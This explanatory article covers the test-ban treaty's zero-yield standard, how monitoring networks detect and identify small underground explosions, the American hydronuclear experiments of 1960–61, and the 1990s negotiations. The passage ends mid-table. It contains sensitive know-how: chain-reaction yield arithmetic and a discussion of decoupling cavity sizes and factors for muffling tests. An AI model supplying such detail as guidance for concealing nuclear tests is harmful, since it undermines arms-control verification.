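# The zero-yield standard and alleged low-yield nuclear tests by Russia and China

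## What the test ban forbids and how small explosions are detected

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size, place or purpose. Governments mainly argue about explosions too small for outsiders to identify from afar, since seismometers on other continents record large ones within minutes. The United States accuses Russia and China of carrying out such small tests, and both deny it. The dispute is hard to settle because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion and its monitoring network cannot reliably identify one that releases less energy than a few hundred tons of TNT.

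The yield of a nuclear explosion is the nuclear energy it releases, which physicists express as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount of energy. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons, or 15 kilotons. The American accusations concern yields of hundreds of tons or less.

### The words of the treaty

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, as reproduced by the University of Oslo, obliges each state in Article I "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each state must also prohibit and prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. No article defines "explosion" or sets a minimum yield for the ban to apply.

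The negotiators left the definition out on purpose. According to the US government's commentary on this part of the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, the United States thought a definition unnecessary and likely to cause problems. The wording came from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground testing. The phrase about "any other" explosion prohibits blasts for canals, mines and other civil works, which China tried to keep legal for much of the negotiation before giving way.

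According to the same commentary, the ban covers nuclear explosions but not other releases of nuclear energy. Power reactors are lawful, as are laboratory shots in which lasers set off fusion in a pellet a few millimetres wide and experiments in which chemical explosives crush plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Preparing for a test is also lawful, because the negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify. Digging new tunnels at an old test site therefore does not by itself breach the treaty.

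To define where an explosion begins, the United States proposed the zero-yield standard after negotiators had spent some time on small permitted yields. The standard bans explosive experiments that become supercritical and allows those that stay subcritical. Sources differ on how firmly the other states accepted it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating parties understand the ban in this way. The physicists de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, write that most other nuclear-armed states have followed this reading, but that the treaty does not spell it out and nobody has formally codified it.

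### What supercritical means

A nuclear explosion is powered by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, which releases energy and about three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the metal, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and some cause further fissions. Let k be the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation.

If k is below 1, the chain dies out and the plutonium is subcritical. One starting fission leads on average to k more, then to k², then to k³, and the total is

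1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

When k = 0.9, the sum is 10, so each starting fission produces ten fissions, including itself. When k = 0.99, the sum is 100. The formula no longer applies at k = 1 because the chain sustains itself. When k is above 1, the plutonium is supercritical, and each generation of fissions is larger than the one before until the metal has expanded so far that too many neutrons escape for the growth to continue.

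The same thing written in terms of time is

dN/dt = αN,

where N is the number of neutrons present and α is their rate of growth. A positive α means a supercritical assembly and a negative α a subcritical one. (The two descriptions fit together, since α is roughly k − 1 divided by the average time between one generation and the next, which in compressed plutonium is of the order of ten billionths of a second.) In an actual experiment α does not stand still. Chemical explosives squeeze the plutonium, α climbs as the density rises, and it falls again as the metal rebounds. In a supercritical test, as de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues describe it, α turns positive for a moment around the point of greatest compression. In a subcritical experiment it stays below zero throughout.

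Because α is in an exponent, small changes in it produce enormous changes in yield. Suppose a chain reaction started from a single fission and k could hold steady at 1.1. After about 390 generations, or about four millionths of a second, the chain would have released as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Another 140 generations would bring it to 500 tons. An experimenter who wants a supercritical test with a tiny yield has to end the reaction within a margin of roughly that size, by choosing how much plutonium to use and how strongly to compress it.

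"Zero yield" cannot mean zero energy. American negotiators pointed out during the talks that any fissile material has some fission yield even when it sits on a shelf, because a few of its nuclei are always splitting. The standard instead forbids supercritical chain reactions, in which k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is greater than 1. An allowed experiment can therefore release more energy than a forbidden one. If k stays at 0.99 and a neutron source starts a billion fissions, the chains produce about 100 billion fissions in total before they die out, releasing as much energy as 0.7 milligrams of TNT. If a single fission starts a chain with k = 1.01 that runs for a hundred generations and stops, it produces about 170 fissions. The standard allows the first experiment and forbids the second, although the first releases more than 500 million times as much energy.

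Low-yield nuclear explosions consume little plutonium. One fission releases about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a yield equivalent to one kilogram of TNT takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ fissions, which consume 0.06 milligrams of plutonium. A 500-ton explosion consumes about 28 grams. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues treat yields from one gram to 100 kilograms of TNT as the range that matters most for policy on very small tests. The top of that range is 1/5,000 of 500 tons. Near the bottom, the chemical explosives that compress the plutonium can easily release more energy than the plutonium does, and a seismometer outside the tunnel would then record mainly a chemical blast.

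### How seismic stations detect an event

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is the treaty's worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, which is still a preparatory commission, runs it from Vienna. The plan provides for 337 facilities, of which 307 were certified as of February 2026. The network detects underground tests mainly with seismic stations, of which 50 primary stations send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations add detail. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive material, 60 listen for very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere, 11 listen for sound in the oceans, and the remaining facilities are laboratories.

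Monitoring involves several tasks, and much of the confusion about small tests comes from treating them as one. The US National Research Council's technical review of the treaty, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), separates detection (whether something happened), location (where it happened), identification (whether it was an explosion or an earthquake) and characterisation (how large it was, whether it was nuclear, and who was responsible). The CTBTO detects and locates events, while the treaty reserves identification for the member states.

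To detect a signal, software at the data centre first compares its average strength over a short window with its average over a long one, and declares an arrival when the ratio passes a set value (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation*). This simple test needs no knowledge of what the signal looks like, which makes it robust but also rather wasteful. Many stations are arrays, clusters of instruments whose records an analyst can add together. Adding them reinforces the signal and partly cancels the noise, so 16 instruments improve sensitivity by up to a factor of four. Software then looks for a place and time from which waves would have reached several stations at the recorded moments, and analysts review the result. The National Research Council counts an event as detectable if at least three stations would record it with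 90 per cent probability, since fewer stations cannot normally locate it.

The size of the signal gives an estimate of the yield. For very small explosions in hard rock the council uses

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

in regions where seismic waves travel well, among them Lop Nur, China's test site, and North Korea. Here m is the magnitude measured from waves that pass through the body of the Earth, and Y is the yield in kilotons. One kiloton gives 4.45, 100 tons gives 3.45 and one ton gives 1.45. Where the rock absorbs more of the signal, as in Nevada or Iran, the constant drops to 4.05, and the same magnitude then implies a yield two and a half times larger.

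About 21 seismic events above magnitude 4 occur worldwide each day. The number grows roughly tenfold for each unit decrease in magnitude, to some 200 a day above magnitude 3 and perhaps 2,000 above magnitude 2. The additional events that a more sensitive network detects are therefore mostly earthquakes.

### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

An explosion pushes outward on the rock in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their line of travel. In an earthquake, two bodies of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Shear waves travel at about 60 per cent of the speed of compressional waves and arrive later, so an analyst can compare the two on a single record. Strong compressional waves with weak shear waves suggest an explosion.

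Large explosions are easier to distinguish from earthquakes because seismologists can compare the waves that pass through the Earth with those that run along its surface. Shallow earthquakes make relatively large surface waves. In small events, the surface waves disappear into the background noise, so analysts need high-frequency records from stations closer than about 1,600 kilometres. The National Research Council reports that analysts have used such records to distinguish explosions from earthquakes at yields as low as a few tons. But the waves in these records pass through the crust and the top of the mantle, the most irregular part of the Earth, so analysts must calibrate the method for each region. Where the crust weakens shear waves, as in much of the Middle East, an earthquake can look more like an explosion.

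Using several stations reduces the risk of mistaking an earthquake for an explosion. An earthquake does not radiate evenly, and its shear waves are weak in some directions. At a single station in one of those directions, it can look like an explosion, but it is unlikely to look like one at several stations spread around the source. The council thinks one or two near stations can often identify a small explosion. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological foundation, is more cautious. Liang quotes its warning, about a small event near Lop Nur in June 2020, that natural earthquakes can produce explosion-like records, particularly when only a single good station has recorded them. The two views are compatible where the local earthquakes are well calibrated, but a government accusing another of breaking a treaty will want records from more than one station.

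Even when a signal clearly identifies an event as an explosion, it does not show whether the explosion was chemical or nuclear. Miners set off several million tons of chemical explosives every year. They usually fire a large charge as a rapid series of small ones, which breaks rock better and produces a long, weak signal, so most mine blasts do not resemble a nuclear explosion. However, a chemical charge that goes off all at once does resemble one. The council concludes that at yields well below a kiloton, showing that an event was nuclear would probably require radioactive debris or a visit to the site.

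### What radioactive gases add

Fission leaves behind products that chemical explosives do not. In an underground test, most of them stay in the melted rock, but xenon is a noble gas, so it does not react with the rock and escapes through cracks. It may escape at once or seep out over weeks or months as falling air pressure draws it to the surface. The IMS measures four radioactive isotopes of xenon. Analysts use their proportions to help tell a test from the reactors and medical-isotope plants that release the same gases, and use weather models to trace a sample back towards its origin. On-site inspectors could also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the soil and has a half-life of 35 days.

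The published performance figures are for explosions of about a kiloton. According to a CTBTO calculation reproduced by the National Research Council, a network of 39 xenon stations would have an 88 per cent chance, averaged over the globe, of detecting a one-kiloton underground test within 14 days if a tenth of its xenon escaped promptly. The council also judges that prompt leaks could be detectable off site in at least half of underground tests near or above a kiloton, even when the testers are experienced.

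The chance of detecting xenon falls quickly as tests get smaller. The amount of xenon is proportional to the number of fissions, so a one-ton test makes a thousandth as much as a one-kiloton test, and a one-kilogram test makes a millionth. Experimenters also commonly fire the smallest devices inside steel vessels strong enough to contain the whole blast, so the absence of xenon in the air does not show whether such a test took place.

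### Decoupling

A state can try to hide a larger test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. This method is called decoupling, and the idea dates from 1959. In an ordinary underground test, the device is packed tightly in rock, and much of the energy melts, crushes and pushes the surrounding rock. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy heats and compresses the gas inside, so the pressure on the wall stays moderate and the rock springs back without permanent damage. Seismologists call the ratio between the signals from these two kinds of explosion the decoupling factor.

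Once the cavity is large enough that the surrounding rock moves only elastically, enlarging it further does not weaken the seismic signal any more. Fully decoupling a one-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of about a kilometre requires a cavity about 25 metres in radius, and the required volume increases in proportion to the yield. If the explosion is too strong for its cavity, the wall cracks or deforms, and the decoupling factor falls steeply.

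The best evidence on decoupling comes from two American explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. The first, Salmon, was a 5.3-kiloton explosion in solid salt that opened a cavity nearly 17 metres in radius. In 1966 the United States fired a 380-ton device, Sterling, inside that cavity. Its signal was about 72 times weaker than the same explosion would have produced in solid salt, equivalent to a yield there of roughly five tons. The often-repeated factor of 70 comes from this one shot. The National Research Council complains that some critics of the treaty have misused the figure to claim that a 70-kiloton test could pass for one kiloton, which nobody has shown, since no cavity could fully decouple so large an explosion.

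In 1976 the Soviet Union conducted a larger test at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, firing 8 to 10 kilotons inside a cavity 74 metres across that an earlier explosion had left in salt. The cavity was too small for the charge and reduced the seismic signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Kitov writes that the cavity hid the explosion from seismologists outside the Soviet Union, but the council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia, and some as far away as Canada, recorded it at magnitude 4.06, and that news reports at the time described it as a decoupled nuclear test. The council's account is stronger because it gives a magnitude and a source for its measurements, while Kitov makes his claim in passing and gives neither.

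Salt is favourable for decoupling, but neither Lop Nur nor Novaya Zemlya, the Russian site in the Arctic, has thick salt, so a tester there would have to dig in hard rock. No state is known to have decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock. Chemical charges of up to about ten tons have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40, but these apply only roughly to nuclear explosions because chemical explosives have a different energy density. The council thinks that a cautious cheat would count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and would stay below 500 tons. At a factor of 20 to 40, a 200-ton explosion in rock would look like one of 5 to 10 tons. In salt, at Sterling's factor, it would look like one of 3 tons.

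Decoupling also makes radioactive xenon more likely to leak. An ordinary test melts the rock around it, which helps to seal in the gases, but a decoupled test does not, and hard rock is full of joints and faults. The muffling is weaker at high frequencies. For a one-kiloton test in a cavity, the factor by which the signal is reduced falls to about 30 at 15 hertz and about 10 at 25 hertz, and stations within regional distance often record frequencies up to 20 hertz.

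Decoupling is easier to engineer at lower yields, and its weakness at high frequencies matters less, because a smaller cavity pushes the frequencies useful for detection above those the ground transmits over hundreds of kilometres. A one-kiloton explosion requires a cavity with a radius of 25 metres, but a ten-ton explosion needs a radius of only about five metres, which is ordinary mining work. The council's doubts about decoupling are therefore persuasive for tests of a kiloton or more, its main concern, but much less so for tests of a few tons, and a test measured in kilograms needs no such cavity.

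### Why published thresholds differ

The National Research Council defines a detection threshold as the size above which a network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an event at enough stations to locate it. The threshold for identifying the event as an explosion is often higher. Published values for the IMS range from about 500 tons down to a few tons, and they do not all refer to the same kind of threshold. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, put the level at about 500 tons in a statement of 17 February 2026 (CTBTO 2026). De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues give 100 tons. Other published values are far lower, as the table shows.

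| Yield | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 500 tons | An explosion that the IMS can identify as consistent with a nuclear test | CTBTO |
| 220 to 560 tons | An event anywhere on Earth that three or more primary IMS stations detect with 90 per cent probability (network of 2007) | National Research Council |
| about 100 tons | An explosion that the IMS can detect worldwide | de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues |
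| 90 to 220 tons | The same 90 per cent test, for Asia, Europe and North Africa only | National Research Council |
| about 20 tons | An explosion in a place of special interest, with good stations within 1,600 km | National Research Council |
| a few tons or less | An explosion at a known test site, with records of old events to compare | a 2020 Livermore study quoted by Liang |

Geography accounts for much of the difference between these figures. A detection limit that holds worldwide must be high enough to cover places where stations are sparse and rock absorbs the signal. The council's figures for a single network range from 90 tons in the best-covered regions, where rock carries the signal well, to 560 tons in the worst case, so 100 and 500 tons could both be fair descriptions of it. Floyd did not explain in his statement how he arrived at his number.

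He speaks of identifying events consistent with nuclear explosions, which requires more than detecting ground motion. The IMS does register smaller events. The same statement mentions two tiny ones from June 2020, but the data alone were not enough to determine their cause.

The data centre's routine bulletin also does not list every event the network could detect. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events that the centre had listed between 2003 and 2025 in a wide area around Lop Nur. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones by a steady ratio, but below about magnitude 4.0 the list contains fewer events than that ratio predicts. By the council's formula, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to roughly 350 tons. Many smaller events must therefore have left traces in the data without reaching the bulletin. This evidence is indirect because it comes from earthquakes and mine blasts rather than nuclear tests,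 but it suggests that the CTBTO's figure is more realistic for everyday practice than the lowest values in the table.

The figure of a few tons depends on using records of earlier events as templates. Waves from two explosions at nearly the same spot take nearly the same path to a station and are distorted in the same way, so their records have nearly the same shape. A computer can compare an old record with successive stretches of new data and look for a match, even when the new signal is too weak to stand out from the noise. Kitov puts the gain at about a factor of ten. The method needs an earlier event close by, within several kilometres for stations at regional distance, so it suits old test sites but would help little with a tunnel somewhere new. It works less well when the noise consists of similar signals, such as the aftershocks of a large earthquake. A match shows only that the new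 event resembled the old one and came from about the same place.

The United States also monitors for nuclear tests with its own seismic stations, satellites and air-sampling aircraft, which the National Research Council rates as better overall than the IMS. Much of this intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot check it, and Washington may know more about a suspicious event than it can show to the governments it wants to convince.

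Even with these improvements, the network will never register yields near zero because it was not built to do so, Floyd said in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview published by Chernenko in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He said that the designers aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tons, that the network now does twice as well, and that he expects further gains. The legal threshold is the point at which a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. Reaching the 500 tons that the CTBTO gives as its network's detection limit takes about 7 × 10²² more fissions.

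### The treaty's legal status

To address this gap, the treaty would let a state that suspects a violation demand an explanation and, if still unsatisfied, ask for inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Neither procedure is available, because the treaty is not in force.

The test ban treaty enters into force only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. After Tonga joined in July 2026, the CTBTO counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, lists the nine states. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. It remains a signatory and still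 runs the monitoring stations on its territory.

In the meantime, most nuclear-armed states observe testing moratoriums that they declared themselves and can end at any time. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties separately requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States has ratified neither the test ban nor the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law. Floyd takes a strong view of the Article 18 obligation and told Chernenko that all 188 signatories have already committed themselves not to test.

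That conclusion is hard to dispute for a full-scale test, but it is debatable for a supercritical experiment that releases as much energy as a few grams of TNT. One argument is that the treaty's purpose is to end all nuclear explosions, so any explosion defeats it. Another is that "defeat" means making the treaty pointless before it takes effect, which a single tiny experiment does not do. Article 18 provides no court or inspector to settle the question.

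The duty can also lapse, but Article 18 requires a signatory to declare that it will never join the treaty. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a resolution on the treaty in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification", which stops short of such a declaration. Some lawyers would base the duty on something other than the signature. *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, a retrospective from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, holds that the Senate's refusal to approve ratification in 1999 did not strip the treaty of its force in customary international law, the body of rules that bind states through general practice. But customary law would have to take its definition of an explosion from what states do, and the nuclear powers accuse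 one another of concealing what they do in experiments of a few grams.

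## Hydronuclear experiments during the 1958–1961 testing moratorium

In 1960 and 1961, while the United States and the Soviet Union were observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, the Los Alamos laboratory carried out 35 experiments in which chemical explosives compressed fissile material. A few of them reached criticality. President Eisenhower had approved the programme on the understanding that these were not nuclear weapon tests, and hardly anyone outside the laboratory knew of it until his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, published a memoir in 1976. Most of the public record comes from Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), a seven-page history that the laboratory published.

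The moratorium was the first between nuclear powers. The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. Each government worded its own pledge, and the two had no agreed definition of a test.

### The safety problem

A nuclear weapon contains chemical explosives, which can go off in a crash or a fire. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if a detonation starting at any single point of the explosive produces no nuclear yield. Most early American fission weapons guarded against an accidental nuclear yield by keeping some or all of the fissile material apart from the explosive. From 1955 designers turned to boosted weapons, in which a small amount of fusion greatly increases the fission yield. These were smaller and lighter, but mechanical separation was difficult and sometimes impossible, so they had to be safe even when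 fully assembled.

Nobody could reliably calculate whether a design met this requirement, because the computers and physical models of the 1950s were too crude. The laboratory had to set off the explosive in a real device and measure the result. A safe design produced practically no nuclear yield, while an unsafe one could produce the equivalent of tons of high explosive. More than a third of 29 Los Alamos tests of boosted designs in the 1955 to 1957 series were safety tests. The last American series before the moratorium, in Nevada in September and October 1958, dealt almost entirely with one-point safety. Some designs seemed to pass and others failed, for reasons the designers did not yet understand.

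In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer reported that the result of a safety test appeared to depend heavily on where in the explosive the detonation began, so a weapon that had passed at one point might fail at another. This raised doubts about the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. Production of some weapons stopped, and the military severely restricted how its crews could handle them. Mechanical safeguards were not feasible for some of the important weapons, and a redesign seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out.

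### How the experiments became "not a nuclear weapon test"

On 26 August 1959 Los Alamos proposed examining the same safety question in experiments that released very little nuclear energy. Each series would begin with an experiment in which no nuclear reaction could occur, proceed in small steps and end below an agreed energy limit.

The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wrote that his people had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood its full implications, whether or not the government announced it. In September John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, replied that Eisenhower had decided to go ahead. The government would not announce the experiments, but according to Kistiakowsky's memoir it planned to have an announcement ready in case it needed one.

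McCone told Eisenhower on 18 December that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound (0.45 kilograms) of high explosive. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December said that the president had approved the series and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the terms of the moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt acknowledge that those terms had not covered small, unobservable experiments. Officials had not discussed such experiments when the moratorium began, and they had no policy on them until the safety problem forced them to make one.

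When Eisenhower publicly announced on 29 December that the suspension would continue, he added that the United States would go on with weapon research, development and "laboratory-type experiments". Officials who knew of the preparations at Los Alamos could recognise them in that last phrase, but Soviet diplomats had no particular reason to make the connection.

### The experiments and their energy

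The experiments took place 15 to 30 metres underground at a remote part of the Los Alamos site. The first was on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed by 11 February. A second, shorter series, in which the detonation started at a different point, ended on 15 March. The team then repeated the process for another weapon in the stockpile, and by 1 April it had answered the most urgent questions. The largest release of nuclear energy up to then was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive, or half a gram.

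The later work was more varied. Some experiments measured how fissile materials respond to pressure, because a lack of such data was one reason safety calculations were unreliable. Others examined a weapon that was about to enter production. Their results were discouraging, and they released up to a hundredth of a pound. The largest release, four-tenths of a pound (about 180 grams), came in June 1961, near the end of the programme, from a modified design without boosting. It was an order of magnitude larger than any other in the Los Alamos series but within the one-pound limit. A release of that size requires about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions and consumes roughly a hundredth of a milligram of fissile material.

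The commonly quoted figure of 35 experiments counts only those by Los Alamos. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, carried out "a smaller number" at the Nevada Test Site, according to Thorn and Westervelt. They do not say how many, but the American total was more than 35 and fewer than 70.

Thorn and Westervelt call all of these experiments hydronuclear, although only a few at Los Alamos reached criticality. Most would now be called subcritical, because the chain reaction died out or never began. The zero-yield standard of the 1990s would therefore have allowed most of the programme and forbidden the few experiments that became supercritical, however little energy they released.

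### What a laboratory can learn from them

A hydronuclear experiment shows how close fissile material comes to a self-sustaining chain reaction when the explosive detonates in a particular way, so a laboratory can use it to judge whether an accident could cause a nuclear yield. It does not show how well the weapon would work in normal use, because boosting starts only after fission has released much more energy than the few grams of TNT equivalent produced in the experiment. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that hydronuclear experiments contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons and cannot adequately assess the performance of existing ones.

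The laboratory could replace the doubtful design of the first weapon the team studied with a safer version only because it happened to have tested that version at full yield well before the moratorium. For the weapon that was about to enter production, the experiments were enough to specify a safe version but not to determine its yield. That weapon had to wait until full-scale testing resumed, and the laboratory then needed a long series of nuclear tests to arrive at a design that was both safe and adequate.

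Los Alamos had a reason to stress these limits, because they support the case for full-scale testing, but the physical point about boosting is still correct. Thorn and Westervelt themselves conclude that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble under a moratorium or a ban.

Thorn and Westervelt's evidence for the safety benefit is less complete. In 1966 an American B-52 bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain, and conventional explosive in its nuclear weapons detonated on impact, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. They write that changes made after the hydronuclear experiments had cut the risk of a sizeable nuclear yield in such an accident by a factor of more than a thousand. They do not give the risk itself, so it is unclear how serious the danger was before the changes.

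The programme also kept people in practice. Less than a year into the moratorium, much of Los Alamos's testing staff had moved to other work, and the laboratory had to assemble a new team.

### Soviet experiments and the one-ton line

The Soviet Union also carried out hydronuclear experiments, and Russian officials published figures for them after the Cold War. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) cites a Russian book from 2000 that counts 89 before 1990: 72 on the surface, 15 underground and two in the atmosphere. Four took place on Novaya Zemlya. An official history edited by Viktor Mikhailov, a former minister of atomic energy, is quoted in the same review as giving "more than 90" and putting the nuclear energy of most of them below 100 kilograms of TNT. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a total of about 100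 and puts all of them below 100 kilograms.

The Soviet experiments seem to have shared some purposes with the American ones. According to the Belfer Center's *Plutonium Mountain*, Soviet scientists at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan studied how conventional explosives affected plutonium and enriched uranium, and how safe weapons were in simulated accidents.

Russia's official list of 715 Soviet nuclear tests generally leaves out experiments that released less nuclear energy than a ton of TNT. That threshold is about 2,200 times the one-pound limit that Eisenhower approved in advance for a particular American programme. But it is a rule for compiling a historical list, so it does not show that Soviet experimenters had permission to go up to a ton during the moratorium.

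| Nuclear energy, as TNT | What the figure marked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 kg (1 pound) | Ceiling for the Los Alamos experiments, December 1959 | Thorn and Westervelt |
| 45 kg (100 pounds) | Ceiling that American officials chose in the late 1970s for experiments under a future test ban | Thorn and Westervelt |
| 100 kg | Level below which most Soviet hydronuclear experiments stayed | Khalturin and colleagues |
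| 1 ton | Level below which the Russian list generally does not count an experiment as a test | Khalturin and colleagues |

The Russian rule has exceptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* explains that the list does include smaller releases if a device failed or if the purpose was safety. A device that failed over Novaya Zemlya on 19 October 1958 is on it, for example, although its yield was close to zero. So energy alone did not decide what counted as a test; it also mattered what the experimenters had intended. Taken literally, the exception for safety would even make tests of the Los Alamos safety experiments, which the American government had declared not to be tests because they were small experiments for safety. (The Russian compilers may not have meant it so broadly, since they treat hydronuclear experiments as laboratory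 work and borrow the term from American usage.)

Another Russian definition, also quoted by Khalturin and colleagues, describes a hydronuclear experiment as one whose nuclear energy does not exceed that of the chemical explosives. Thorn and Westervelt similarly propose calling an experiment a nuclear explosion only when its fission energy per gram is at least comparable to that of high explosive, about one kilocalorie. Both definitions depend on how much energy is released, whereas the zero-yield standard depends on whether the chain reaction grows. The June 1961 experiment could therefore violate the zero-yield standard without counting as a nuclear explosion under an energy-based definition.

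The Soviet and American totals are not directly comparable. Russian officials call experiments without a chain reaction "hydrodynamic," and Khalturin and colleagues infer that they use "hydronuclear" only for experiments that reach criticality. If so, most of the 35 Los Alamos experiments would not count as hydronuclear in Russian usage.

None of these accounts dates the Soviet experiments, so they do not show whether any took place during the moratorium. The official list has no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960, but hydronuclear experiments would not appear on it. The answer may be in a 1998 Russian work by Andryushin and colleagues, which includes a list of the hydronuclear experiments, according to *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin, 2001).

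### Whether the United States broke the moratorium

There is a case that the American government kept to the moratorium. Eisenhower had promised to suspend nuclear weapons tests, but there was no agreed definition of a test, and he had publicly reserved the right to conduct laboratory experiments. The largest release of nuclear energy in the experiments was smaller than the energy from half a pound of ordinary explosive. Most of the experiments produced no self-sustaining chain reaction, and none could have given the United States a new boosted weapon. Even some opponents of nuclear testing accepted this case. Herbert Scoville, reviewing Kistiakowsky's memoir, wrote that the experiments were "not bomb tests because there was no nuclear yield". Thorn and Westervelt point out that his reason was mistaken, because the yields were negligible but not always zero.

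On the other side, the laboratory had treated one-point safety shots as nuclear tests before the moratorium, including most of its last series in Nevada. It then pursued the same question on a smaller scale under another name. The work also went beyond checking weapons already in service, since it included measuring materials and helped specify a weapon not yet in production. The United States also didn't tell the Soviet Union, which was relying on the American promise, how it had interpreted that promise. If officials had been sure that Moscow would accept the distinction, they would have had less reason to withhold the announcement they planned to have ready.

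The American government has the stronger argument on the wording, because its promise not to test never defined hydronuclear experiments as tests, and applying the 1996 standard to 1960 would be an anachronism. But a moratorium also depends on each side believing that the other has stopped. The secrecy of the experiments counts against the United States because it denied the Soviet government the chance to object or to claim the same freedom openly.

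In the late 1970s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive test ban, the Carter administration decided after long internal argument that the treaty should still allow experiments like those at Los Alamos, with yields up to 100 pounds, or 250 times the largest release of 1961. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the laboratories' experience during the moratorium drove much of that argument, although most of the officials involved did not know about that experience.

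### The end of the moratorium

There is no sign that the experiments contributed to ending the moratorium. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, renounced it on 31 August 1961, and Soviet testing resumed the next day. The Los Alamos programme was still secret, and its underground experiments, with yields equivalent to 180 grams of TNT or less, were far too small for foreign seismometers to detect. The official list has 59 Soviet tests for 1961, including a bomb of at least 50 megatons on 30 October. A campaign of that size must have taken long preparation, so it is unlikely to have been an improvised reply to the experiments.

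Los Alamos stopped its hydronuclear experiments when the Soviet Union resumed testing and President Kennedy ordered the laboratories to prepare for full-scale tests. The team that had run the hydronuclear experiments restored some of the skills the United States needed to resume underground testing quickly in Nevada.

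## How negotiators moved from small permitted yields to zero, 1993–1996

The question of whether very small experiments count as nuclear tests arose again in the 1990s, during negotiations for a permanent treaty. Congress had imposed a moratorium on American testing in October 1992, and President Bill Clinton extended it the following July. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), Clinton at first had in mind a test ban of limited duration that would permit a low explosive yield. During 1993 his officials argued about a limit of one kiloton. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty of unlimited duration that bans nuclear explosions of any size.

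The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, opened the talks in January 1994. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five also met in private to settle what they called "activities not prohibited". Other delegations held few discussions of the ban's scope in the first year and a half, because they assumed that they had to wait for the five. The fullest account of the bargaining is UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history by Rebecca Johnson, who followed the talks for her own organisation, the Acronym Institute. (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute.)

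### The exemptions each power wanted

The American delegation said publicly that the treaty should not be a "threshold treaty", one that permits explosions up to a stated yield, but the Clinton administration privately counted any yield up to 1.8 kilograms (four pounds) as zero. The figure came from a warhead safety standard. By then the United States called a warhead one-point safe if an accidental blow had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms, and officials regarded that amount as a reasonable margin for error. The 1.8-kilogram limit was ten times the largest yield in the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961.

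The other four wanted more, as the figures in UNIDIR's history show.

| State | Yield limit it sought | Other exemptions it sought |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | An easy right to leave the treaty after ten years (until January 1995) |
| Britain | about 45 kg | Safety tests in "exceptional circumstances" (until April 1995) |
| Russia | 10 tons | None formally, but it showed interest in peaceful nuclear explosions |
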